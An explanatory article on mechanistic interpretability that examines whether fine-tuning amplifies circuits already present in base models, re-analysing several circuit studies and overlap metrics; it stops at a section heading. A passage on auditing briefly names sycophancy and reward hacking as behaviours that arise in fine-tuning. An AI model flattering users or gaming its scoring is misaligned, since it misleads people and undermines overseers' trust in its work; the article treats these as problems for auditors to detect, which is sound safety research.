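# What counts as a pre-existing circuit when a base model is compared with its fine-tuned version

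## Circuits, fine-tuning and the claim that training amplifies what is there

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning trains the same network further, usually on far less data, to follow instructions, do arithmetic, write code or refuse certain requests. The fine-tuned model often does well at tasks the base model did badly or not at all.

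Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. A popular view in the field is that fine-tuning improves a model mostly by strengthening circuits (small working parts of the network) that pretraining had already produced. Whether this amplification claim is true depends a good deal on what "already" means, which is hard to discuss without knowing what a circuit is and how researchers test for one.

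### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Circuit research still leans on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token of the input, the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts out as an encoding of that token. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. If x is the vector as it enters a layer, then

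x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the network turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. A head has two pairs of weight matrices. The query and key weights determine where it reads. The head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can see, then gives more attention to tokens whose keys better match the query. The value and output weights determine what it writes. They extract information from the tokens that received attention and add it, in a particular direction, to the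 current token's stream. Training can change where a head reads without changing what it copies, or vice versa.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a larger set of neuron values, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that, roughly, attention heads route information while MLP layers transform it and retrieve facts.

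A component is a head, an MLP layer or a neuron treated as one unit. An edge is the influence of one component's output on a later component's input. Because components add their outputs to a shared residual stream, each one can in principle influence every later one. Elhage and colleagues showed how to measure an edge's strength from the weights by multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. An edge can therefore be close to zero in one model and strong in another with the same components.

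A circuit is a subgraph of this network, the set of components and edges that researchers consider responsible for a task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the answer to 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that one name has occurred twice. Others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers then copies the remaining name to the output.

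### How researchers find and score a circuit

The crudest test is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what stops working. The obvious way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the output being near its usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who did what but keeps the information about grammar.

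Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Whatever the two prompts share, such as being in English or being about a location, stays the same in both runs, so the test cannot detect the components that handle it. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt the researcher used.

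The direction in which activations are copied also matters. Copying them from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can disagree. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally do this job, took over. A test of necessity alone would have made the name movers look nearly irrelevant.

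Path patching intervenes on a single edge by changing a component's output only along the route to one chosen target, rather than for everything downstream. This lets researchers distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the output to the rest of the circuit.

Once they have a candidate circuit, researchers usually report its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the performance survives:

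faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(model)

Here F can be any measure of success at the task. For the Mary-and-John sentences, it was the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit alone scored about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's score.

It is easy to read too much into that number. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model's score but was easier to prove incomplete because it left out parts that the model falls back on. The score also depends on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation, including what value to insert, at which token positions, and whether to cut components or edges. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation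 Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem with patching, where changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can change the interpretation.

Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between two models because each score is relative to its own model's performance. Suppose a base model gets 40% of answers right and its circuit alone gets 36%. After fine-tuning, the model gets 80% and the same components alone get 60%. Faithfulness has dropped from 0.90 to 0.75, although the circuit alone now gets far more answers right. These figures support both the conclusion that the old circuit improved and the conclusion that it no longer explains the behaviour.

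### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind. Developers supply prompts with good responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training fewer parameters. It leaves an original matrix W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) used LoRA to train about 20 million parameters in a model of 2 billion. After training, developers can add BA to W permanently, which leaves the network with the same shape as before.

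Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers often apply these methods in sequence. Tulu-3, a published training recipe, applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning to the Llama-3.1 base model. The size of the change varies greatly, even within one recipe. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that the final reinforcement-learning update was 45 times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3 than in the 8-billion version. The location of the change also varies, and *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) cites evidence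 that reinforcement learning concentrates it in a small subnetwork.

In their standard forms, these methods all change the strength of components and edges that the architecture already provides, without adding a head, a layer or a neuron.

### Strong and weak forms of the claim

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is in which box. According to the abstract, their findings suggest that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the ...", wording that later work keeps returning to. By the following year, *Constructive Circuit Amplification* treated it as background that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits and does not create entirely new mechanisms, and built a training method on that claim.

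The strongest form of the claim is that the base model already uses the circuit for the same task, that the fine-tuned model uses it with each component in the same role, and that the whole improvement comes from the circuit working more strongly. The weakest form is only that the fine-tuned model does the task with components the base model also had. This is true of nearly every fine-tuned model, because reweighting adds no components, so it gives almost no information about any particular one.

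A pair of sentences can distinguish the strong form of the claim from the weak form. Suppose a base model scores near chance on the Mary-and-John task and its fine-tuned version nearly always gets it right. The base model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and then the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. If the strong form is right, the base model's logits must favour "Mary" in the first case and "John" in the second, even if only slightly, and ablating the circuit must remove the difference. The weak form can be true even if the base model treats the two sentences exactly alike.

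Findings tend to fall between pure amplification and the creation of something new. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Foundation-Sec, a model fine-tuned for cybersecurity, with the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on spotting malicious PowerShell commands. It concludes that security training reweighted an inherited circuit rather than building a detector from scratch. But the training also added new associations, through the MLP layers, between particular commands and the decision to block. Not everything inherited grew stronger, since patching the late heads had a larger effect in the general model than in the specialist. It seems fair to call the circuit inherited, but "amplified" overstates what training did to it.

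### Three readings of "pre-existing"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for at least three situations.

The base model may merely encode the information that the task needs. Researchers usually establish this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A base model might represent which name occurred twice but have no mechanism that uses that fact to produce its answer.

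A base model may already have a complete mechanism that runs only under some conditions. Gupta and colleagues found a clear case when they studied how models abandon a correct answer if the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). Most of the base models they tested follow such hints in plain text. In the chat format that assistants use, most of these models rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to produce the behaviour in chat format, largely through heads that an aligned model also relies on.

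The base model may also already run the mechanism, perhaps weakly, on the task as given. Only this case, an active mechanism, fits the strong form of the claim that training amplifies what is there. Encoded information and mechanisms that need other conditions are both latent capacity. They could support the behaviour if the input, activations or weights changed, but they do not produce it without such a change.

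### Why it matters for auditing

Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task). An auditor who examines a base model before release would want to know which of these behaviours its fine-tuned versions will show. This matters especially when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and nobody can inspect every version. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting the capabilities that arise in fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems.

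The difficulty of an audit depends on which reading holds. An active mechanism is the easy case, because the auditor can run the task, find the faint version of the behaviour, and ablate the parts responsible. If the mechanism needs other conditions, the auditor has to guess them. In Gupta and colleagues' study, testing only in chat format would have missed hint-following in most of the base models, while testing in plain text would have revealed it. Encoded information is harder still to audit, because a base model encodes a great many things, and the auditor can't tell from a list of them which ones training will connect to the output.

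*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tests which methods, applied before fine-tuning, can predict the components that matter afterwards. It scores each method by how far its selection overlaps with the 50 most influential components of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. A method designed to anticipate the changes from fine-tuning achieved more overlap than methods that analyse the original model as it is. The comparison covered four tasks, all chosen in advance and solved perfectly by the fine-tuned model, whereas an auditor looking for problems seldom knows the relevant task beforehand.

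## The two case studies behind the claim

The amplification claim in its current form goes back to two case studies. Prakash and colleagues published theirs in early 2024. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) aimed to extend the result to the Mary-and-John task in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They had presented a first version at a workshop in 2024. As recently as October 2026, Gupta and colleagues concluded that post-training seems to change when and how strongly models use a circuit they already had.

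### Seven boxes

Each prompt in the 2024 study lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Nothing moves between boxes, so the model only has to look up which object is in the box. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. An earlier version of the task put the box first, as in "Box F contains the apple". Prakash and colleagues reversed the order so that a model could not succeed just by finding the earlier text that matched the final phrase.

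Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B was fully fine-tuned on the same arithmetic. None of this training was meant to teach anything about boxes, yet Goat and FLoat each got 82% of the prompts right, compared with 66% for the base model and 67% for Vicuna.

The researchers used path patching to find the base model's circuit, taking replacement values from prompts with random objects, labels and questions. The method ranks heads by their effect on the probability of the right answer but gives no natural cut-off. They kept 90 heads, then dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. A head that works at two token positions counts twice. They later repeated the search in the two arithmetic models.

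| Group | What it does | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | At the first mention of the box label, gather information about that part of the list | 5 | 39 | 38 |
| Position Detectors | At the label in the question, pick up where in the list the right object is | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Position Transmitters | Carry that position to the last token | 7 | 28 | 29 |
| Value Fetchers | From the last token, attend to the object at that position and copy it to the output | 40 | 68 | 68 |
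| Total | | 72 | 175 | 175 |

The base model seems to identify the box's position in the list, say third, and then retrieve the third object, rather than store "apple" with "Box F" and read it off.

The evidence for these roles comes from pairs of prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about the third box, and another, with different objects and labels, asks about the first. If a group of heads carries position, copying its activations from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the third object in the second prompt. That object doesn't appear in the first prompt, so the heads can't have copied it from there. Similar pairs test for the object and the box label. An automatic search then identified the heads in each group that carried each kind of information. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors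 carried position. The Structure Readers passed none of the tests and are named only for where they attend.

The same heads performed the same functions in all three fine-tuned models. The Value Fetchers performed theirs better than in the base model, by 20% in Goat. Patching activations from the arithmetic models into the base model also suggested that this group contributed to the improvement.

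### How much of the gain the old heads deliver

Prakash and colleagues then kept the 72 heads they had found in Llama-7B and ablated all the other heads in each of the four models. They left the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

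Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. This is good evidence that the base model's circuit is still present after fine-tuning and still accounts for most of the model's performance on the task.

A faithfulness of 0.89 sounds nearly complete. But the amplification claim is about where the improvement came from, and faithfulness does not measure that. The study does not calculate how much of the improvement the old heads account for, although its table contains everything needed:

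share of gain = (circuit after − circuit before) / (full model after − full model before)

For Goat this is (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44%. For FLoat it is 0.06 / 0.16, or about 38%. On their own, the old heads produce less than half of the improvement in either model.

The two numbers differ so much because the base model was already fairly good. If arithmetic training had done nothing for the 72 heads, they would still have scored 0.66 inside Goat, for a faithfulness of 0.66 / 0.82, or 0.80. The scale effectively starts at 0.80, and 0.89 is a little under halfway up it. If the base model had been guessing, at 0.14, the scale would have started at 0.17, and a score of 0.89 would have been impressive.

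Vicuna has the highest faithfulness of the three fine-tuned models, at 0.97, but almost no improvement over the base model. The score shows that training on conversations left the circuit intact, but it can't be evidence that training amplified anything.

The shares are rough. Each accuracy comes from 500 prompts and so has a standard error of about 0.02, which is large relative to the 0.07 difference of interest. Accuracy also doesn't divide neatly among heads. The old heads may contribute more when the newer ones are also active, in which case 44% understates their part in the intact model. On the other hand, the circuit includes every MLP layer by definition, so the old heads' share also includes any gain from improvements in those layers.

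### Where the rest comes from

The circuits that the researchers found by searching Goat and FLoat from scratch are more than twice the size of the original, and each keeps 54 of the original 72 heads in the same groups. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds heads to the circuit that do the same jobs as the old ones. The word "enhances" in their title therefore describes only part of their account.

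Some of the difference in circuit size may come from the search itself. The search started from 200 heads in the arithmetic models and 90 in the base model, and the same 1% rule then pruned both sets. Had it started from 200 heads in Llama-7B, it might well have ended with more than 72.

In a strange result from an appendix, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% when the researchers kept only Goat's 175 heads in the untuned base model and ablated the rest. This rise is more than two thirds of what arithmetic training achieved, although no weights had changed. The researchers suspect that Llama-7B contains heads that work against the right answer, and that ablation removed their effect. The result is fairly direct evidence of latent capacity in the base model, but it also suggests that fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing interference, which most people wouldn't call strengthening a circuit.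 The effect depends heavily on which heads remain, since keeping FLoat's 175 heads raised the base model's accuracy only to 69%.

A few heads also appear to change roles. Five of Llama-7B's Value Fetchers, which copy the answer, are listed in Goat's circuit as Position Transmitters instead, which help other heads find the answer. This change could easily be noise in the search, because four of the five are still Value Fetchers in FLoat, which was trained on the same data as Goat.

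A bigger gap is that the new circuits are incomplete at the step that is supposed to have improved. Removing all 40 Value Fetchers from the full base model cuts its accuracy to 19%, but removing all 68 from Goat only cuts it to 41%, and the same test leaves FLoat at 51%. Something outside the identified circuits can evidently fetch objects in those two models, perhaps backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. The circuits' faithfulness scores, 0.99 for Goat's and 1.00 for FLoat's, do not reveal this.

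### Is it the same mechanism, and is it better?

To show that fine-tuning kept a mechanism, researchers need to describe it correctly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they rely only partly on position to look things up. In lists of 20 items, position explained behaviour well near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle. The models also found answers by matching the item named in the question to its partner in the list, and by using a direct pointer to the answer.

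Only two of these options, position and the direct pointer, are possible in the box prompts. The object comes before its label, and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the object's token cannot carry the label that the question asks about. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that earlier position-only accounts of seven-item lists had low faithfulness, and a result in the 2024 study's appendix is consistent with this. When Prakash and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt that supplied the activations, patching the Position Transmitters produced the predicted object at most 38% of the time. If Llama-7B uses a mixture of methods, arithmetic training could have changed the mixture, and a test for position alone might still have shown the same function before and after. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not compare base models with fine-tuned ones, so whether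 this happened remains open.

It is also unclear how general the improvement was. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested Llama-7B and FLoat on the original version of the task, with the box before the object and two worked examples in the prompt. When nothing had moved, the base model got 97.9% right and FLoat 89.3%. When at least one operation had changed the contents of the box, they got 4.3% and 5.9%, and neither beat a random baseline. The prompts differ enough that these figures don't contradict the earlier ones. But they suggest that arithmetic training improved a particular kind of lookup in a particular sentence order, not entity tracking in general.

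Prakash and colleagues say that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that more of both are needed to know whether the result is typical. In their ethics statement, they go further and suggest that responsible development of base models could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. Their one task, looking up objects in boxes, is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

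### Training GPT-2 on the task itself

Chhabra and colleagues took a more direct approach by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on 6,360 examples of the Mary-and-John task and searching for the circuit again at several points, from 1 epoch (one pass through the data) to 100. Their measure was again the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

Wang and colleagues had found that the base model already gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Training could still widen the margin, because the right name had an average probability of only 49%, and most of the remainder went to words other than the two names. The base model's logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. After 100 epochs of training, the difference was 26.83, or odds of about 450 billion to one.

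| Epochs | Logit difference, full model | Contribution of new heads | Share of gain from the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.20 | 78% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 | 89% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 0.91 | 96% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 0.37 | 100% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 | 99% |

Chhabra and colleagues report the first three columns. The last column uses the same calculation as for the boxes, with 3.10 as the original circuit's score before training.

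These results are much more favorable to the amplification claim. Newly recruited heads matter in the first few epochs, but then their contribution shrinks even though their number keeps growing. By epoch 25, the original circuit accounts for nearly all the gain.

The set-up favours that outcome. The training data came from 15 sentence templates, the base model already had a circuit that solved them, and the easiest way to reduce the error further was presumably to strengthen that circuit. Other kinds of fine-tuning had much less effect. GPT-2 had a logit difference of 5.39 after fine-tuning on instructions, 4.50 after mathematics, and 3.46 after Wikipedia text, which is slightly below the base model. Chhabra and colleagues also found amplification in a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, which GPT-2 small could also do before fine-tuning. Neither they nor Prakash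 and colleagues tested a task that the base model fails.

### Three things called amplification

Chhabra and colleagues use "circuit amplification" for three kinds of change.

In the simplest kind of change, a head does its old job more strongly. After fine-tuning, the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right one more strongly. The negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, also grew stronger. They should have weakened if training simply promoted whatever helped, so it seems more likely that training scaled up the whole circuit.

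Amplification also covers cases where heads outside the circuit start to do what its members do. The method of solving the task stays the same, but the set of heads carrying it out changes. This amplifies the circuit if "circuit" means the method, but extends it if "circuit" means the set of heads.

The remaining kind is a change of role, and their example is L10H10, which Wang and colleagues had classed as one of eight backups for the main name movers. After three epochs of fine-tuning, its direct contribution to the logit difference had risen from 0.4 to 1.8, and it had become a main name mover itself, alongside the existing ones. This change is not counted in the contribution of new heads, because the backups belong to the original circuit. The high shares in the table therefore include any changes of role within that circuit.

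In the workshop version of the study, Chhabra and colleagues argue more fully that a head's change of role counts as amplification. After training, L10H10 attends and writes much as the original name movers did. When they ablate it, other heads compensate, as they do when the original name movers are ablated. So L10H10 has taken on the existing role of the heads it was backing up, and the model has more of the same mechanism.

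This is a good argument that L10H10 ends up as a name mover, but a weaker one that the change was one of strength, which depends on what the head did before fine-tuning. The original circuit study has better evidence on that point. Wang and colleagues examined the eight backups with nothing ablated and found that four of them, including L10H10, already behaved much like name movers, attending to the right name and copying it, but weakly. They had labelled heads "backup" if their effect passed a 2% threshold once the main name movers were ablated, and they call the choice of eight arbitrary. So L10H10 did the same job before and after fine-tuning, but about four and a half times as strongly after, and "amplification" seems a fair word for the change.

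"Strengthening" would not describe the change in every backup. L11H2 paid more attention to the repeated name and mainly promoted that name, which is the wrong answer. To turn L11H2 into a name mover, fine-tuning would have to reverse this behavior rather than strengthen it. Yet "a backup became a name mover" would describe both kinds of change. Chhabra and colleagues report that some of the backups became name movers and give L10H10 as their example. Each of the others would need its own before-and-after comparison.

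Their experiments with corrupted data apply the idea of an old mechanism even more loosely. In one, they trained GPT-2 to finish the sentence with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. L9H9 now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the other one. The negative name movers also switched targets, and the heads that had steered attention away from the repeated name hardly mattered. Chhabra and colleagues say this training changed existing mechanisms and added no new ones.

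That description has some support. The changes were concentrated in heads that already belonged to the circuit, and retraining on the correct sentences soon restored a circuit much like the original. But the changed heads produce the opposite answer by promoting what they used to reject. If that still counts as the old mechanism, it is hard to think of any change fine-tuning could make to a head that would count as a new one, and only the weak form of the claim remains.

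## What makes two circuits the same circuit

Two circuits can count as the same because they have the same components, the same edges between components, the same role for each component, or the same overall algorithm. A circuit can keep one of these properties and lose another, so whether GPT-2 small kept its old mechanism after training on wrong answers depends on which property must stay the same.

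### Four criteria

Components are the easiest part of a circuit to compare, but two circuits can have the same components and different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched models from the open Pythia family for the edges involved in copying a word. They then ran each model with only the edges found under every condition they tried. Pythia-1.4b got about 12% of the prompts right this way, and about 97% when they kept the same components but restored all of their outgoing edges.

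Circuits with the same edges can differ in the roles of their components. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when the sum passes a threshold. It computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. Training that only moves the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the neuron's role but leaves every component and edge in place. In a real model, the name mover L9H9 seems to undergo the same kind of change when it switches to promoting the repeated name.

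A model's components can keep their roles while its algorithm changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. If such a model were trained further to use the table regardless of the cue, the heads could still copy and the MLP layers could still look up answers. Nearly every component would then keep its role, but the model would answer half of the prompts by a different algorithm.

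The criteria can't be ranked from loosest to strictest, because an algorithm can also persist when its components are removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2's name mover heads, other heads copied the name instead. Whether two models share an algorithm also depends on how finely it is described. Every model that passes the box test can "look up the object in the box", but two such models could differ on whether they "find the object's place in the list, then fetch whatever is there".

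The strong form of the amplification claim needs all four kinds of sameness. A count of shared heads bears directly on only the first.

### Two scores for the same overlap

Even that count supports opposite headlines, depending on the denominator. If A is the old circuit and B the new one, the two usual scores are

containment of A in B = (number of parts in both) / (number of parts in A)

Jaccard similarity = (number of parts in both) / (number of parts in either)

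Suppose a base model's 72-head circuit lies wholly inside the fine-tuned model's 175-head circuit. This is close to the result of Prakash and colleagues, who call the circuits of their arithmetic models approximately a superset of the original. Containment is 72/72, or 1.0, while Jaccard similarity is 72/175, or 0.41. It would be true to report either that the entire base circuit persists or that most of the fine-tuned circuit (103 of 175 heads) is new.

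The actual overlap is lower. If a head counts only when it stays in the same functional group, 54 of the 72 heads remain, which gives a containment of 0.75 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.28.

Both scores depend on circuit size. Jaccard similarity can't exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger's, so it falls when one search returns extra heads, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Containment can be high simply because the containing circuit is large. A random 175 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would include, on average, about 17% of any other set of heads by chance.

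### Every edge exists at some strength

It is tempting to picture fine-tuning as adding a wire between two heads, but a transformer has no missing wires to add. Each component reads the whole residual stream. Leaving out the normalisation step, component r receives

x_r = Σ a_w, summed over every component w upstream of r

where a_w is the output of w. The edge from w to r is just the term a_w in this sum, and it is there whether or not r makes any use of it. For its effect to be exactly zero, r's input weights would have to ignore precisely the direction in which w writes. Trained weights will almost never do that.

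An edge belongs to a circuit if its measured effect passes some threshold. ACDC, the automatic search that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, removes an edge when doing so changes the model's output by less than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.010, an edge whose effect grows from 0.009 to 0.011 during fine-tuning counts as new, while one that grows from 0.02 to 0.20 counts as pre-existing, although it changed far more. In the Pythia models, changing the threshold by a factor of about 2.5 changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three.

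*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes another common rule, which is to rank the edges and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Under this rule, an unchanged edge can drop out of the circuit if fine-tuning strengthens other edges enough to reach the target without it.

Researchers also have to decide what to count as one edge. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, counts 2,041 candidate edges in GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, count about 32,500 in the same model because they treat the query, key and value inputs of every head as separate destinations. A claim that fine-tuning created an edge would be more informative if it included the edge's strength before and after fine-tuning, measured on the same graph.

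### How much circuits vary when nothing has changed

Before putting a difference down to fine-tuning, one needs to know how much two circuits differ when both come from the same model.

The most thorough answer comes from networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit, ran each as a separate network, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

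The same network can be read as many different circuits because the reading depends on the threshold chosen to separate "0" from "1" in a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.3 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 0.7 it is an AND gate. The network is the same in both readings, so a researcher who reads the neuron as OR before fine-tuning and AND afterwards may have changed only the threshold.

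The median number of readings grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training the network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. It's hard to say what this implies for language models, which are much larger but also perform far more tasks. The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the variety too, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit.

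Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that does the Mary-and-John task on its own, with every other edge set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. Each circuit kept under 4% of the model's edges and always preferred the right name to the wrong one. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041.

Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance. By the sizes they report, chance would give about 46 shared edges, so the real overlap is about twice that, even though the search penalised overlap. Twenty searches without the penalty are a better guide to ordinary variation. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of those circuits, only 20 appeared in all of them. But 20 random circuits of that size would have covered about 15,000 edges and shared none, so the searches were drawing on a limited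 pool. In the penalised runs, a common core of 11 edges reached over 90% accuracy by itself, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the circuits have no common core. Chen and colleagues reply that the core is dispensable once the task is split by the order of the names, since other circuits can then handle each half without it.

They also found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7%. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head L10H7 and on to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed L10H7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. With nothing to direct its attention, it presumably attends evenly to the whole sentence and lowers each name's score once per occurrence, so the repeated name ends up with the lower score. If this guess from the wiring is right, the three edges solve the task by counting, which is nothing like the 26-head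 circuit's method. The intact model may not rely on a circuit that works in isolation.

The range of circuits a search can find also depends on what the circuits must reproduce. Using another method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the least similar pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.34. When they required circuits only to get the task right, the lowest similarity fell to 0.06.

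### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences are meaningful. In their copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model must produce the target. They used five conditions, drawing the words from four frequency bands in the training data and a control mixture. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models three times under each condition, with fresh words each time, which gave them 75 circuits. The last column of the table shows how much the edges found in only one condition help in other conditions, compared with how much they help in their own, when added to the edges common to all conditions.

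| Model | Jaccard, same condition | Jaccard, different conditions | Benefit elsewhere, relative to own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different frequency bands differ slightly more than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the largest model, circuits from different bands have a Jaccard similarity of 0.37, but two searches with words from the same band agree hardly any better. A researcher with one circuit per band couldn't make that comparison and might well conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different routes. Two other results count against that conclusion. The edges that look specific to one band help almost as much with the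 others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved internal activations from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

"Interchangeable" is still a little strong for Pythia-1.4b. Circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, while circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The explanation given is that the rare-word circuits are larger. The work also covers only one family of fairly small models, and its second task, matching a verb to its subject, had fewer tests.

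The two-rule transformers show that the same method can find a real difference. Repeated searches under one rule found circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.79. Searches under different rules found circuits with a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of that size. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, which is better evidence of two mechanisms than the low overlap.

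### High overlap can mislead too

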